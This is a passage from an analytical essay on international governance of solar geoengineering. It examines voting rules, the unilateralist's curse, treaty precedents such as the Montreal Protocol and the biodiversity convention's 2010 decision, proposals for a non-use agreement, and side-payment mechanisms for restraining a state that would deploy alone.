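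*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) shows why letting each government follow its own judgement leads to bad decisions. In one of its examples, any of twenty advanced nations could cool the Earth with sulfate aerosols. Nineteen decide against it, but one expects more benefit than harm and goes ahead. The unilateralist's curse is the tendency of such groups to act too often, because the most optimistic member decides for everyone. It can arise even if the members are unselfish and their estimates are not too high on average. A free driver, by contrast, would act even if everyone agreed about the facts.

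In the model, an action has a true value V, and each of N actors estimates it with a random error. If V is negative and each actor has a probability p of wrongly thinking it positive, the chance that at least one acts is 1 − (1 − p)^N. When V is −1 and the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, p is about 16 per cent. The chance that at least one acts is then about 50 per cent with four actors and 97 per cent with twenty.

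The voting rule makes a large difference. The next table shows this for five judges who each independently get the answer wrong 10 per cent of the time.

| Votes needed to act | Harmful act goes ahead | Beneficial act is blocked |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 41% | 0.001% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.05% | 8.1% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.001% | 41% |

Requiring unanimity creates the reverse problem, because the most pessimistic judge decides the outcome. Bostrom and colleagues treat vetoes, such as those in the UN Security Council, as another form of the unilateralist's curse.

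Suppose harmful and beneficial proposals are equally common. Requiring a fourth vote from the five judges blocks a further 0.81 per cent of the harmful ones and 7.29 per cent of the beneficial ones, which is worthwhile only if a wrongful deployment is more than nine times as bad as a wrongful refusal. At Weitzman's ratio of three to one, the judges should therefore use a simple majority, but the five blocs should require four votes. The thresholds differ because three yes votes against two from such accurate judges make a proposal nine times as likely to be beneficial as harmful, while three yes votes from blocs with different interests show only that three blocs would gain.

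These numbers hold only if the governments err independently. If all five relied on the same climate model, they would all err at the same time, and every voting rule, including a supermajority, would let a harmful act through 10 per cent of the time.

Bostrom and colleagues suggest that actors share their evidence, allow for the curse when judging alone, or hold a majority vote among those able to act. They are less sure who should vote. If two of three capable actors favour a project and almost all of the millions it would affect oppose it, a vote among the three seems wrong. Limiting the vote to capable actors would also exclude countries that could have built the technology but decided against it, which would tilt the vote towards enthusiasts. But a nation that intends to deploy whatever the result arguably shouldn't vote on a decision that would bind only those willing to obey it. An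 SAI assembly would have to decide whether to give a vote to any free driver that wanted one but refused to accept the outcome.

*Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, an online essay, argues that the unilateralist's curse is not a flaw in every group of independent actors, because rational ones can correct for it. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* defends the curse on historical grounds. Bostrom and colleagues concede that much progress came from people who defied their contemporaries, but they add that successes may be easier to remember than failures, and that older societies had strong pressures to conform, which the curse may have helped to offset. The historical defence is weaker for SAI, because one government's mistake would affect every country at once.

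### Strategic votes

Judges who consider when their votes matter may not vote according to their own evidence. *Convicting the Innocent* (Feddersen and Pesendorfer, 1998) showed that a unanimity rule can make a jury likely both to convict the innocent and to acquit the guilty, and that the risk of convicting an innocent person can increase with the jury's size. Under this rule, a juror's vote changes the verdict only when all the others vote to convict. In that case the others have probably seen evidence of guilt, so a juror whose own evidence suggests innocence has reason to disregard it. If every juror does this, a unanimous conviction is much weaker evidence of guilt than it seems.

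The same thing can happen to the five judges if they must all agree. Suppose again that harmful and beneficial proposals are equally common and that a wrongful deployment is three times as bad as a wrongful refusal. If the other four judges vote honestly and all say yes, the odds that the proposal is beneficial are 729 to 1, even if the fifth judge's own evidence is against it. The fifth judge should therefore vote yes despite that evidence, which means honest voting isn't stable. When all five settle on the same strategy, a judge with evidence against the proposal still votes yes 34 per cent of the time. Harmful proposals then pass 1.2 per cent of the time, and beneficial ones fail 29 per cent of the time.

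A simple majority does better on both counts, because honest voting is stable under it and both error rates stay at 0.9 per cent. When four votes out of five are required, strategic judges let through 0.2 per cent of harmful proposals and block 7.4 per cent of beneficial ones. Strategic voting therefore does far more damage under unanimity than under a rule that allows one dissenter.

Real groups don't always behave this way. In *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules*, Guarnaschelli, McKelvey and Palfrey (2000) found that laboratory juries convicted fewer innocent defendants under unanimity than under majority rule. *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (1997) adds communication between jurors and the possibility of a mistrial to the theory. Under certain conditions, jurors then vote honestly and unanimity outperforms every other rule. Participants in *Experimental Study of Strategic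 Voting* also behaved differently when they voted in sequence rather than all at once.

Diplomats talk for months before they vote, so the case against unanimity on these grounds is weaker for an SAI assembly than for a jury that votes without discussion. But governments want particular climates as well as the right answer, unlike jurors, who all want the right verdict. Bloc A would have reason to stress the risk to the monsoon whatever its scientists thought, and E would have reason to play it down. An assembly could ask independent scientists to judge the facts by simple majority and then let governments vote on the level of cooling by supermajority. That would help only if governments didn't choose the scientists for their views.

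### Choosing a rule before interests are known

Many economists and philosophers think that groups should choose their voting rules behind a "veil of ignorance", before members know how they will fare. Grüner, Engelmann and colleagues (2020), in *Minority Protection in Voting Mechanisms*, tested how well people do this. Their 130 participants considered a project that a group of five could adopt or reject. They saw how much each member might gain or lose, and with what probability, and chose how many votes the project should need to pass. They then learned their own gain or loss and voted. Each participant chose a threshold for 21 sets of possible gains and losses.

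In one example, each of five members had a two-thirds chance of gaining €2 and a one-third chance of losing €5. Two losers would lose €10 in total while three winners would gain only €6, so the project should need four votes. In general, the best threshold is n × L / (L + G), rounded up to a whole number, where n is the number of voters, L is the average loss among losers and G is the average gain among winners. If losses are three times as large as gains, the threshold for five voters is 3.75 votes, rounded up to four, the same number that Weitzman's rule requires of the five blocs.

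Participants raised the threshold when losses were larger, but by less than half as much as they should have. They picked the best threshold 34 per cent of the time. If everyone had then voted honestly, the thresholds they picked would have captured 63 per cent of the gains available under the best thresholds. Using a simple majority every time would have captured 59 per cent, so letting participants choose the rule helped only slightly. In 16 per cent of cases participants protected the wrong minority, and these cases caused 59 per cent of the shortfall.

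Participants also tended to raise the threshold when losses became more likely, although only the size of the gains and losses should matter. Governments could make the same mistake with SAI. If many countries expect to lose, their votes already count against deployment, so raising the threshold as well would count their objections twice.

Nobody would know all the effects of SAI when it started, so an assembly would learn about them over time. Freer, Martinelli and Wang (2019), in *Collective Experimentation*, studied how groups vote while they are still learning, using 96 students in groups of three. Each group could try a risky project that would eventually pay each member either 500 or 50 tokens, with equal odds, or take a safe option that paid everyone 350. Members who stood to gain might learn this during the trial. Half the students voted by majority at every stage, including once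 midway through the trial, while the others had no midway vote.

Groups with the midway vote earned an average of 3.03 tokens less than the safe option would have paid, while groups without it earned 14.43 less. The students were too optimistic and often voted for the risky project without any sign that they would benefit. The midway vote stopped some of these projects before the group could adopt them for good. In theory, the midway vote should have done harm. If one member learns of a gain, the other two may stop the trial because each fears being outvoted at the end if the other joins the winner.

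This supports regular votes on whether to continue SAI, especially in its early years. It is less useful for a mature programme, because students who stopped the project lost only its possible gains, whereas ending SAI after decades of use could bring termination shock.

The threshold experiment by Grüner and colleagues also kept participants from knowing their own positions, which governments may know. If the five blocs had an equal chance of being in any of the five positions, all of them would choose the four-vote threshold, because it has the lowest average loss. Once they know their positions, A prefers unanimity, B four votes, C three, D two and E one, because each bloc chooses the threshold that delivers its own ideal point. A majority vote on the threshold would then settle on three votes and 0.5 °C, the same result as if the blocs had voted directly on cooling by simple majority.

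Real governments are somewhere in between. They know whether their countries are hot or cold and whether they could deploy SAI themselves, so a likely free driver knows that the rule would mainly restrain it. They know much less about how SAI would affect their rainfall. People who know their interests also don't always choose selfishly. Grüner and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which concern for the group's total gains could lead participants to pick rules that worked against their own interests. But those participants had far less at stake than a government whose citizens face extreme heat or a failed monsoon.

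States probably know their interests on temperature too well for a veil of ignorance to help much, but they may still have time to agree on a threshold before they know their interests on rainfall. Better regional forecasts would make SAI safer to use, but they would also make it harder to agree on a fair threshold. Governments could also adopt a rule that takes effect only decades later, since they know less about what they will want then, but this would leave the free driver unrestrained in the meantime.

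## Voting rules and moratoria in existing treaties

Weitzman found few precedents for binding international votes, but some exist. The members of the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, can tighten its limits by a vote that also binds members who opposed the change. The International Monetary Fund has used weighted voting since the 1940s. Governments accepted these arrangements under conditions that mostly don't hold for stratospheric aerosol injection (SAI). Governments decide by consensus in the UN climate convention and in the biodiversity treaty, whose members have discouraged geoengineering since 2010.

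### Binding votes in the ozone treaty

Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in 1987 to limit chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and other substances that destroy ozone. They expected the science to change, so they included a quick way to revise the limits, called adjustment. After expert panels assess the evidence, the parties can change the amount and timing of the cuts. They can also change a substance's official ozone-depleting potential, which determines how heavily it counts towards a country's limit. Governments must receive any proposal at least six months before the meeting that will consider it, and the parties vote only if they cannot reach consensus.

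Under the original treaty, an adjustment needed the support of two-thirds of the parties present and voting, and those supporters had to account for at least half of the parties' total consumption. The consumption requirement protected the largest users. The London Amendment of 1990, published by the UN Environment Programme (UNEP), replaced it with a requirement for separate majorities among developing countries and among the other parties, so neither group can impose an adjustment on the other.

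Under the Montreal Protocol, an adjustment binds every party, including any that voted against it, and no parliament has to ratify it. It normally takes effect six months after the parties receive formal notice, according to the treaty text quoted in *Adjustments to Annex E of The Montreal Protocol*. To control a new substance, the parties need an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it. The parties used both methods in Copenhagen in November 1992. An adjustment moved the end of CFC production in rich countries from 2000 to 1996, and the Copenhagen adjustments bound all parties, according to the UN's *Montreal Protocol Handbook*. An amendment added another group of chemicals, HCFCs, but only for countries that ratified it.

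The adjustment procedure is close to Weitzman's proposal for a binding supermajority vote on a quantity, but the parties have adopted every adjustment so far by consensus. The possibility of being outvoted may have made lone objectors more flexible. The procedure is good evidence that governments will agree to binding votes, but it provides little evidence of whether they obey after losing one.

The *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987) scheduled a cut in CFCs to half their 1986 level and made it the default. The cut would go ahead unless two-thirds of the parties voting, representing at least two-thirds of consumption, decided otherwise. Opponents therefore needed a large coalition to stop it, while countries with just over a third of consumption could protect it. Weitzman's rule similarly favours the safer course.

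Several features of the treaty and the problem made these votes acceptable. Every country benefits from a thicker ozone layer, so governments argued about the speed and cost of the cuts but not about whether ozone loss was bad. A vote could change the limits only on substances that each party had already agreed to control. From 1990 a common fund paid developing countries' extra costs, and members restricted trade in the controlled substances with non-members. A party that still objected could leave on a year's notice after an initial four years.

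An SAI treaty could copy the ozone treaty's narrow scope and right to leave, but its members would disagree about the direction of change as well as the speed. Trade restrictions would also be harder to design. Countries that stayed out of the ozone treaty risked losing access to chemicals they wanted to buy, whereas a free driver needs mainly aircraft and sulfur, so other states would have to threaten to restrict unrelated trade.

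Separate majorities for different groups, the safeguard that reassured large users of CFCs, could even strengthen the free driver. Suppose only D and E can deploy SAI, and any change needs a majority of those two blocs as well as a majority of A, B and C. D and E must then both agree to any change. If E has already raised cooling to 1.5 °C, it can block every cut, although the other four blocs all want one.

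### Weighted votes at the International Monetary Fund

Each IMF member has the same small number of basic votes, plus votes in proportion to its quota, the sum it subscribes to the fund. Quotas broadly follow the size of a country's economy. Most decisions need a simple majority of the votes cast, but the most important ones, such as changing quotas, need 85 per cent of all votes. The United States has about 16.5 per cent, so it can block these decisions alone. In December 2010, for example, the fund's governors approved a reform that gave emerging economies more votes, but it took effect only in January 2016, after the US Congress agreed to it.

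The members can also amend the IMF's founding agreement. An amendment needs the approval of three-fifths of the members, together holding 85 per cent of the votes, and it then binds every member. A few protections, including the right to withdraw, can change only if every member agrees. Rich countries accept the system because members that contribute more money get more votes, and borrowers accept it because they may need loans that they could not get elsewhere on the same terms.

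A similar SAI assembly would give more votes to countries able to deploy. If E got extra votes, the other four blocs shared the rest equally, and Weitzman's three-quarters rule still applied, E would need more than half of all votes to move the result from 0.2 to 0.5 °C, and would still lose 0.25 compared with acting alone. To get its full 1.5 °C, E would need more than three-quarters of the votes, and then the assembly would restrain nobody. Unlike IMF members, who gain something from the fund that they can't produce alone, E can already produce all the cooling it wants.

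The European Union comes closer to Weitzman's population votes. Its member governments pass most laws with the support of at least 55 per cent of states, which must contain at least 65 per cent of the EU's people. The laws bind states that voted against them, and the EU's court can fine those that disobey. But governments accepted these votes as part of a much larger bargain that includes access to a common market, and they kept unanimity for most foreign policy. An assembly that dealt only with SAI would have much less to offer a country that expected to lose the vote.

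### Consensus in the climate convention

The parties to the 1992 UN climate convention have never agreed on a voting rule for ordinary decisions. Since their first conference in 1995, they have applied all their draft rules of procedure except the one on voting, partly because oil exporters opposed majority decisions. They decide by consensus, meaning that no party formally objects when the chair proposes to adopt a text. In 2011, Papua New Guinea and Mexico proposed allowing votes as a last resort, but their proposal did not succeed.

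The convention allows amendments to pass by a three-quarters vote if consensus fails, the same threshold as in Weitzman's main example. But an amendment binds only the countries that later accept it. A country that loses the vote can carry on as before, so the threshold does not restrain a free driver.

Consensus also depends on the chair's judgement. At the 2010 conference in Cancún, the Mexican chair adopted the main agreements over Bolivia's objection. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 10–21 November 2025* (2025) describes a similar dispute in Belém, where Panama, Uruguay and several others protested that the president had adopted a decision on adaptation while they were trying to raise points of order. He suspended the session for more than an hour and said he regretted not knowing about their requests, but the secretariat confirmed that the decisions stood.

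A chair might override a small country's objection to an SAI agreement, but overriding a state able to deploy SAI would achieve little, because the agreement needs that state's cooperation. Such a state may also be absent from the negotiations. The United States, for example, announced in January 2026 that it would leave the climate convention.

### How the default decides who holds the veto

When governments decide by consensus, the existing rule stays in force until they all agree to change it. The free driver can therefore block a ban if SAI is allowed by default, while objectors can block approval if SAI is prohibited until states agree to allow it.

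The effect grows with the voting threshold. The next table shows where voting among the five blocs stops from two starting points if cooling changes in small steps and every rise or cut needs the same number of votes.

| Votes needed for any change | Result starting from no cooling (°C) | Result starting from 1.5 °C (°C) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 4 of 5 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 5 of 5 | 0 | 1.5 |

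With a simple majority, the starting point doesn't affect the outcome. Under unanimity, the blocs stay where they start, because A blocks the first rise and E blocks the first cut. The total loss is 0.750 from the first starting point and 3.375 from the second. Weitzman's rule requires four votes for a rise but only two for a cut, so the blocs reach 0.2 °C from either starting point.

This analysis assumes that the blocs obey the law. A ban gives A a real veto only if it binds E, or if breaking it has consequences for E. Otherwise E can still do what it chooses, even though the legal default is no deployment.

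### The 2010 biodiversity decision

In 2010, the parties to the Convention on Biological Diversity adopted the nearest thing to a global ban on SAI, decision X/33, paragraph 8(w). According to the text reproduced in the Convention's *Climate-related Geoengineering and Biodiversity*, they sought to ensure "that no climate-related geo-engineering activities that may affect biodiversity take place" without effective global controls. The restriction lasts "until there is an adequate scientific basis on which to justify such activities" and governments have properly considered the environmental, social, economic and cultural risks. A footnote extends it to any technology that deliberately reduces sunlight on a large scale and may affect biodiversity, which would include SAI.

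The parties made an exception for small, controlled scientific studies that are needed to gather specific data and have undergone a prior assessment of their environmental effects. The parties didn't specify who would judge when the scientific basis was adequate, so a government that wanted to deploy could claim that it already was.

The paragraph's opening words weaken the geoengineering text further. They invite "Parties and other Governments, according to national circumstances and priorities" to consider a list of guidance that includes the text. An invitation to consider guidance creates no legal duty. A later working paper from the Convention on Biological Diversity also calls the text guidance. Campaigners usually call it a moratorium, while Hassan (2024), in *Reflecting on Solar Geoengineering and Biodiversity*, describes the convention's approach as discouraging large-scale geoengineering.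 Hassan's description fits the legal text better, although governments can still give a non-binding norm political weight.

Governments have done little to put the 2010 decision into practice. In 2012 the parties to the Convention on Biological Diversity noted that there was "no common understanding" of which institution should control geoengineering, and asked one another to report what they had done under the decision. In a later decision, available from the UN treaty database InforMEA, they noted that "very few Parties" had replied.

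The United States signed the convention in 1993 but never ratified it, so one of the countries best able to deploy SAI isn't a party. The 2010 text invites non-member governments to follow the guidance too, but they take no part in adopting it.

In Cali in 2024, the parties reaffirmed the 2010 decision and urged one another to implement it. ETC Group (2024), which campaigns against geoengineering, reports that they acted by consensus and argues that the call for implementation went further than the 2010 text. Consensus would let any party block a repeal. But a country wouldn't need a repeal to deploy geoengineering, because the decision isn't legally binding.

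The parties met again in Yerevan in October 2026. Carbon Brief's *COP17* (2026) lists biodiversity and climate change among the subjects discussed. The scientific decisions highlighted in the Convention on Biological Diversity's *UN Biodiversity Conference charts Yerevan Pathway to accelerate global action for nature* (2026) cover subjects such as invasive species and synthetic biology, but not geoengineering. The talks on finance showed how consensus can soften a commitment. Carbon Brief reports that some large economies wanted more countries to pay for nature protection, but the final text merely lets potential donors "signal interest" in confidential consultations.

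### What governments have asked for since

Switzerland has twice tried to start a wider process at the UN Environment Assembly, a forum open to every UN member. In 2019 it and several other countries proposed that the UN's environment programme assess geoengineering and its governance. The United States and Saudi Arabia opposed the draft, and its sponsors withdrew it. In 2024 Switzerland proposed an expert group. Many African countries, along with several Pacific and Latin American ones, wanted a text that favoured non-use because they feared that a new expert group would make SAI look more acceptable. The talks failed again, leaving the informal moratorium in place, according to Calma, in *Go ahead and alter the atmosphere, no one's going to stop you*.

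The assembly's rules allow a simple majority to pass resolutions, but its members prefer consensus. A vote in 2024 might have produced a nonbinding resolution. The two failures had different causes. In 2019 opponents of international control resisted even an assessment, while in 2024 some of the strongest supporters of a ban helped block a process they thought too permissive.

African environment ministers renewed their opposition to solar geoengineering in July 2025. *African Ministers Call for a Non-Use Agreement on Solar Geoengineering* reports that they rejected any role for the technology in addressing climate change and called for a global non-use agreement. The page was published by the Solar Geoengineering Non-Use Agreement, which campaigns for such an agreement, so it isn't a neutral account. The ministers' position still complicates the simple model in which the hottest countries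 want the most cooling. Ministers from a hot continent may distrust whoever would control SAI, expect it to disrupt their rains, or fear that it would excuse rich countries from cutting emissions, so a country's temperature alone is a poor guide to how its government would vote.

The EU has moved towards the same position on deployment but left more room for research. Its scientific advisers urged it to "proactively negotiate" a global regime and to oppose deployment while permitting limited outdoor research, according to Climate Home News' *EU should push for global deal to curb solar geoengineering, advisors say*. On 21 April 2026 the member governments called for a moratorium on deployment, close monitoring of geoengineering initiatives and full use of the precautionary principle. The Council of the European Union's *Council conclusions on EU energy and climate diplomacy* (2026) also commit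 the EU to further talks on international governance, including of research.

These conclusions state a policy but do not legally ban SAI within the EU. *From moratorium to mandate*, a comment from the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, welcomed them because a start-up was already raising tens of millions to develop technology it hoped to sell to governments. None of the governments in these negotiations has announced a plan to deploy. A government that opposes new rules may want to keep the option open, or it may dislike international environmental controls in general.

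### The case for a non-use agreement

In *Solar geoengineering*, Biermann, Oomen, Gupta and colleagues (2022) make the fullest argument for a ban. They argue that nobody can fully understand the risks before deployment, and that the prospect of a cheap remedy would weaken efforts to cut emissions. They also doubt that existing international institutions could control SAI fairly, because powerful countries would dominate the decisions. If that is right, an assembly like the one Weitzman proposed would lend respectability to decisions that a few states made for everyone.

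Biermann and colleagues want each government to commit to deny public funding for the development of solar geoengineering, ban outdoor experiments on its territory, refuse patents, not deploy technology developed by others, and oppose making solar geoengineering a policy option in international bodies. Willing countries could start without waiting for consensus. The agreement would slow development as well as prohibit use, so it could work partly by keeping the technology from becoming available.

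A lasting ban on outdoor experiments and public funding would go further than the biodiversity decision, which permits small experiments and could end once governments have enough evidence. The ban would make that evidence much harder to obtain. Supporters accept this because they think research can create interest groups that later push for deployment, and can make deployment cheaper for a country that wants to act alone.

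### Whether a ban would restrain a determined state

In the example, E loses 0.375 if it gives up SAI entirely under a non-use agreement, compared with 0.325 under Weitzman's rule and 0.25 under a simple majority. E therefore has less reason to accept a non-use agreement than either voting rule. If E does not sign and faces no penalty for deploying, the outcome is the same as if the other blocs had not signed either. If E does sign, D can gain 0.2 by breaking the ban.

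A penalty above 0.375 would deter state E, and other states would have time to impose one. Stratospheric aerosol injection (SAI) needs many flights every day for decades, so a state couldn't do it secretly or in a single act. No existing aircraft can carry large loads into the tropical stratosphere, so a ban on developing one could add years of delay. Pressure would work best early, before stopping the programme could cause termination shock, the rapid warming that follows if injection ends suddenly.

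The treaty banning anti-personnel landmines is a mixed precedent. The United States, Russia and China never joined, but most other countries did, and the legal trade in these weapons almost disappeared. Then in 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland, all of which border Russia, gave notice that they would leave because they felt less secure. Members had kept to the ban while they thought they could do without the weapons. Extreme heat could put similar pressure on a non-use agreement. If E's loss from each missing degree rose from 0.25 to 1.00, E would lose 1.5 by obeying the ban, and the penalty would have to be four times as large.

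In *Toward an evidence-informed, responsible, and inclusive debate on solar geoengineering* (2024), Parson, Buck and colleagues criticise the non-use proposal, partly because it would restrict research that could inform later decisions. A state facing a disaster might deploy anyway, with a poorly tested method and no agreed plan for monitoring it. Other governments would also understand the effects less well, so they would find it harder to decide whether to oppose the programme or help run it more safely. Supporters of the proposal reply that better preparation would make deployment more likely. Both effects are plausible, and nobody has good evidence about which is larger.

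A permanent ban also can't adapt if governments' wishes change. Suppose further warming raises every bloc's ideal point by 1 °C, so that even A wants 1 °C of cooling. A ban that everyone obeyed would then produce a total loss of 2.0, compared with 0.70 under Weitzman's rule and 3.375 under free driving. Under a moratorium that the parties could lift by consensus, all five would agree to the first degree of cooling, and the loss would be 0.75.

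## Paying likely deployers to hold back

A free driver has little reason to accept a vote or a ban that gives it less cooling than it wants, but penalties or side payments might persuade it. A side payment is a transfer that a country receives only if it changes how much it deploys, whereas compensation goes to countries that a deployment harms. Under Weitzman's rule, which sets cooling at 0.2 °C, the other four blocs gain enough to cover E's loss of 0.325 several times over.

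### Bargaining over the level of cooling

The economist Ronald Coase argued in 1960 that people who harm one another can often settle by bargaining. If neighbours lose more from a factory's smoke than the factory would lose by stopping, they can pay it to stop. When bargaining costs nothing and everyone knows what each side stands to lose, the parties should agree on the outcome with the lowest total loss whoever has the legal right to decide, and the law affects only who pays whom.

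Countries can't each buy their own amount of cooling, so they have to bargain over a single level. Sinn (1993) makes the same point about water quality, which ordinary prices can't set because all users get the same quality.

The table shows the smallest payment each bloc would accept to leave cooling at a given level when it could raise that level alone. The last column shows how much the paying blocs gain compared with E's 1.5 °C, before subtracting their payments.

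| Level (°C) | E | D | C | B | Lowest total payment | Gain to the payers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.175 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.175 | 2.100 (A, B, C, D) |
| 0.5 | 0.250 | 0.075 | 0 | 0 | 0.325 | 2.250 (A, B, C) |
| 0.2 | 0.325 | 0.150 | 0.075 | 0 | 0.550 | 1.950 (A, B) |
| 0 | 0.375 | 0.200 | 0.125 | 0.050 | 0.750 | 1.125 (A) |

Paying E isn't enough, because A and B would also have to stop D and C from adding cooling. Holding all three to 0.2 °C takes payments of at least 0.55 in total. A and B each gain 0.975 before payments, so any total between 0.55 and 1.95 could leave all five blocs at least as well off as under free driving.

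A would not pay for a complete halt, because going from 0.2 °C to zero would cost A another 0.2 and save it only 0.15. Bargaining therefore stops at 0.2 °C, the same level that Weitzman's rule selects. If an enforceable ban gave A a veto, the other four blocs could instead pay A between 0.15 and 0.2 to consent to 0.2 °C. As Coase's argument predicts, cooling ends up at 0.2 °C whether A pays or is paid.

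C and D are odd recipients of payment, since both prefer 0.2 °C of cooling to what E would do alone. They can ask for money only because they expect the others to keep to the deal if they break it. A and B could threaten to stop paying E if D added any cooling, and if D believed them, it would hold back without being paid. But the threat isn't very credible, because once D had raised cooling to 0.8 °C, A and B would still do better by paying E 0.175 to add no more than by letting E raise it to 1.5 °C.

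### Waiting for someone else to pay

A and B would each gain even by paying the whole 0.55 alone, but each would prefer the other to pay it. Suppose each must decide whether to offer the money without knowing the other's choice, and they split the bill if both offer. If they follow the same strategy, each offers 61 per cent of the time, so about 15 per cent of the time neither offers and E deploys as it likes.

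The problem gets worse with more payers. If A and B were replaced by twenty equal countries, each would gain only about 0.1 from the deal. None would pay 0.55 alone, so a country that expected the others to give nothing would give nothing either.

Ecuador ran into this difficulty after it offered in 2007 not to drill for oil in part of Yasuní National Park. It asked other countries for $3.6 billion in return, about half of what it expected the oil to earn. By 2013 it had received only about $13 million, and the president abandoned the plan.

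### Claims that the payers can't check

E knows better than anyone else how much cooling it wants. If it claims an ideal point of 2.0 °C, it can demand 0.45 for accepting 0.2 °C, when its true loss is 0.325. If A and B believe the claim, they also think the deal stops E from cooling by 2.0 °C, so each expects to gain 1.35 instead of 0.975.

A and B could refuse to pay and see where E stopped. To keep up the pretence, E would have to go half a degree past its true ideal point and lose 0.375 a year, three times what it would gain each year from the lie. But A and B would also lose at least 0.975 each for every year the test lasted. They would do better to pay the extra 0.125 unless they were at least 94 per cent sure that E was lying. In this example, private information is therefore more likely to make A and B overpay than to stop them reaching a deal.

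The danger of failure is greater when E might value deploying more than the others value its restraint. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, studied a single seller and a single buyer who each know only their own valuation of an object. The valuations are independent, and each could fall anywhere in a known range. If the ranges overlap, no bargaining procedure can guarantee a sale whenever the buyer values the object more than the seller does, unless an outsider adds money or someone has to take part against their interests. The result covers every procedure, including long negotiations, because a scheme in which both sides report their valuations honestly can reproduce the outcome of any game in which they choose their best strategies.

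In their main example, both valuations are equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The best procedure completes a sale only when the buyer's valuation exceeds the seller's by at least 0.25. It misses about 44 per cent of the worthwhile sales but loses only about 16 per cent of the total possible gain, because the missed sales are those with the smallest gains.

In one procedure that achieves this, both sides name a price and trade at the midpoint if the buyer's price is higher. A seller who values the object at 0.5 asks for 0.58, hoping for a better price, and a buyer who values it at 0.7 offers only 0.55. They don't trade, although a sale could have benefited both.

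With SAI, E is selling its restraint, and A and B are the buyers. If everyone knew that E would lose at most 0.6 by holding back and that A and B would gain at least 1.5, they could agree on a fixed payment of 1.0 without reporting anything. Myerson and Satterthwaite's result wouldn't apply, because the ranges don't overlap. But E might lose as much as 2.5 from each missing degree. If it did, it would lose 3.25 by being held to 0.2 °C, more than the 1.95 that A and B would gain, and the best level would be 0.8 °C. Unlike Weitzman's vote, bargaining can take such differences into account. But these are also the cases in which A and B can't tell whether E is desperate or bluffing.

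### Paying for honest answers

Economists have designed payments that remove the incentive to bluff. *Mechanism Design for the Environment* (Baliga and Maskin, 2003) surveys several, including the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves mechanism. This mechanism bases what each participant pays or receives on the others' reports, so nobody can get a better price by lying.

Suppose C and D have already agreed to keep to 0.2 °C, and A and B negotiate with E as a single buyer. A and B report that E's restraint is worth 1.95 to them, and E reports that it costs 0.325. The deal goes ahead because the reported value exceeds the reported cost. A and B pay the 0.325 that E reported, and E receives the 1.95 that they reported. If E claimed a cost of 0.45, A and B would pay 0.45, but E would still receive 1.95. If E claimed more than 1.95, the deal would fail and E would lose its profit of 1.625.

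The mechanism also needs someone to provide that 1.625, the difference between what E receives and what A and B pay. The shortfall is as large as the whole net gain from the deal. If A and B report separately, it rises to the full 1.95 that E receives. Each bloc values restraint enough to justify the deal without the other, so neither report changes the decision and neither bloc pays anything. An outsider would have to cover the shortfall, but no country is an outsider because all countries share the climate.

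Charging every country a fixed fee could fill the gap, but some countries would then pay more than they gained and would want to leave. Another mechanism in Baliga and Maskin's survey, by Claude d'Aspremont and Louis-André Gérard-Varet, balances the budget if each participant expects the others to be honest. Myerson and Satterthwaite point out that some participants may still expect to do worse under this mechanism than without a deal.

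Compulsion would solve this problem. Baliga and Maskin argue that when nobody can escape the effects of pollution, a scheme can control it efficiently only if participation is compulsory. Bierbrauer (2009), in *On the Legitimacy of Coercion for the Financing of Public Goods*, asks when it is right to force people to pay for public goods they don't value. He finds that a well-meaning planner can achieve efficiency, but that the right to refuse is valuable protection against a malevolent ruler. Governments have no common ruler, and many would fear a malevolent one. A voluntary payment scheme for SAI will therefore sometimes result in exaggerated claims or missed deals.

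The difficulty also depends on who controls the decision at the start. Figueroa (2026), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Multi‐Asset Bilateral Trading*, treats ownership as one of the main forces that shape a negotiation over two assets. Peter Cramton, Robert Gibbons and Paul Klemperer showed in 1987 that partners with roughly equal shares in a single asset can divide it efficiently even when their valuations are private. An efficient agreement is much harder to reach under free driving, because E can act alone and so has something close to sole ownership of the decision.

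### A fund for potential free drivers

Bakalova and Belaia (2023), in *Stability of Efficient International Agreements on Solar Geoengineering*, set aside the problem of private information and ask whether the payers could raise enough money. Their basic model is like Weitzman's, but with squared losses. Countries decide whether to join an agreement, and its members set geoengineering at the average of their ideal levels. Members that want no more than this pay into a fund. The fund pays the members that want more, the potential free drivers, to keep to the agreed level. If the fund falls short, the contributors get their money back and the agreement collapses.

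With squared losses, the five blocs would choose 0.6 °C of cooling. D's loss at that level is 0.04 and E's is 0.81, so the fund needs at least 0.85. Without an agreement, E would set cooling at 1.5 °C, so A, B and C would pay up to 1.89, 1.53 and 0.99, or 4.41 in total. The payment could be anywhere from 0.85 to 4.41, depending on bargaining power.

Bakalova and Belaia prove that the payers can always afford the minimum in the basic model. If m is the average ideal point and h the highest, a driver with ideal point k loses (k − m)² at the agreed level, which is at most (h − m)(k − m). A payer with ideal point x gains (h − x)² − (m − x)², which is at least 2(h − m)(m − x). Ideal points above the average exceed it by the same total as those below fall short of it, so the payers' total gain is at least twice the drivers' total loss.

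To get a rough picture of who would pay whom, Bakalova and Belaia used earlier estimates of how SAI would affect the economies of 18 countries and the European Union in 2050. They measured cooling by the sunlight the particles would keep out. The best level for the 19 together was 3.84 watts per square metre, enough to offset roughly a doubling of carbon dioxide. Venezuela, the free driver, would choose 8.39. If losses grow with the square of the distance from each party's ideal level, free driving is worse than no deployment when the highest ideal level is more than twice the average, as it is here.

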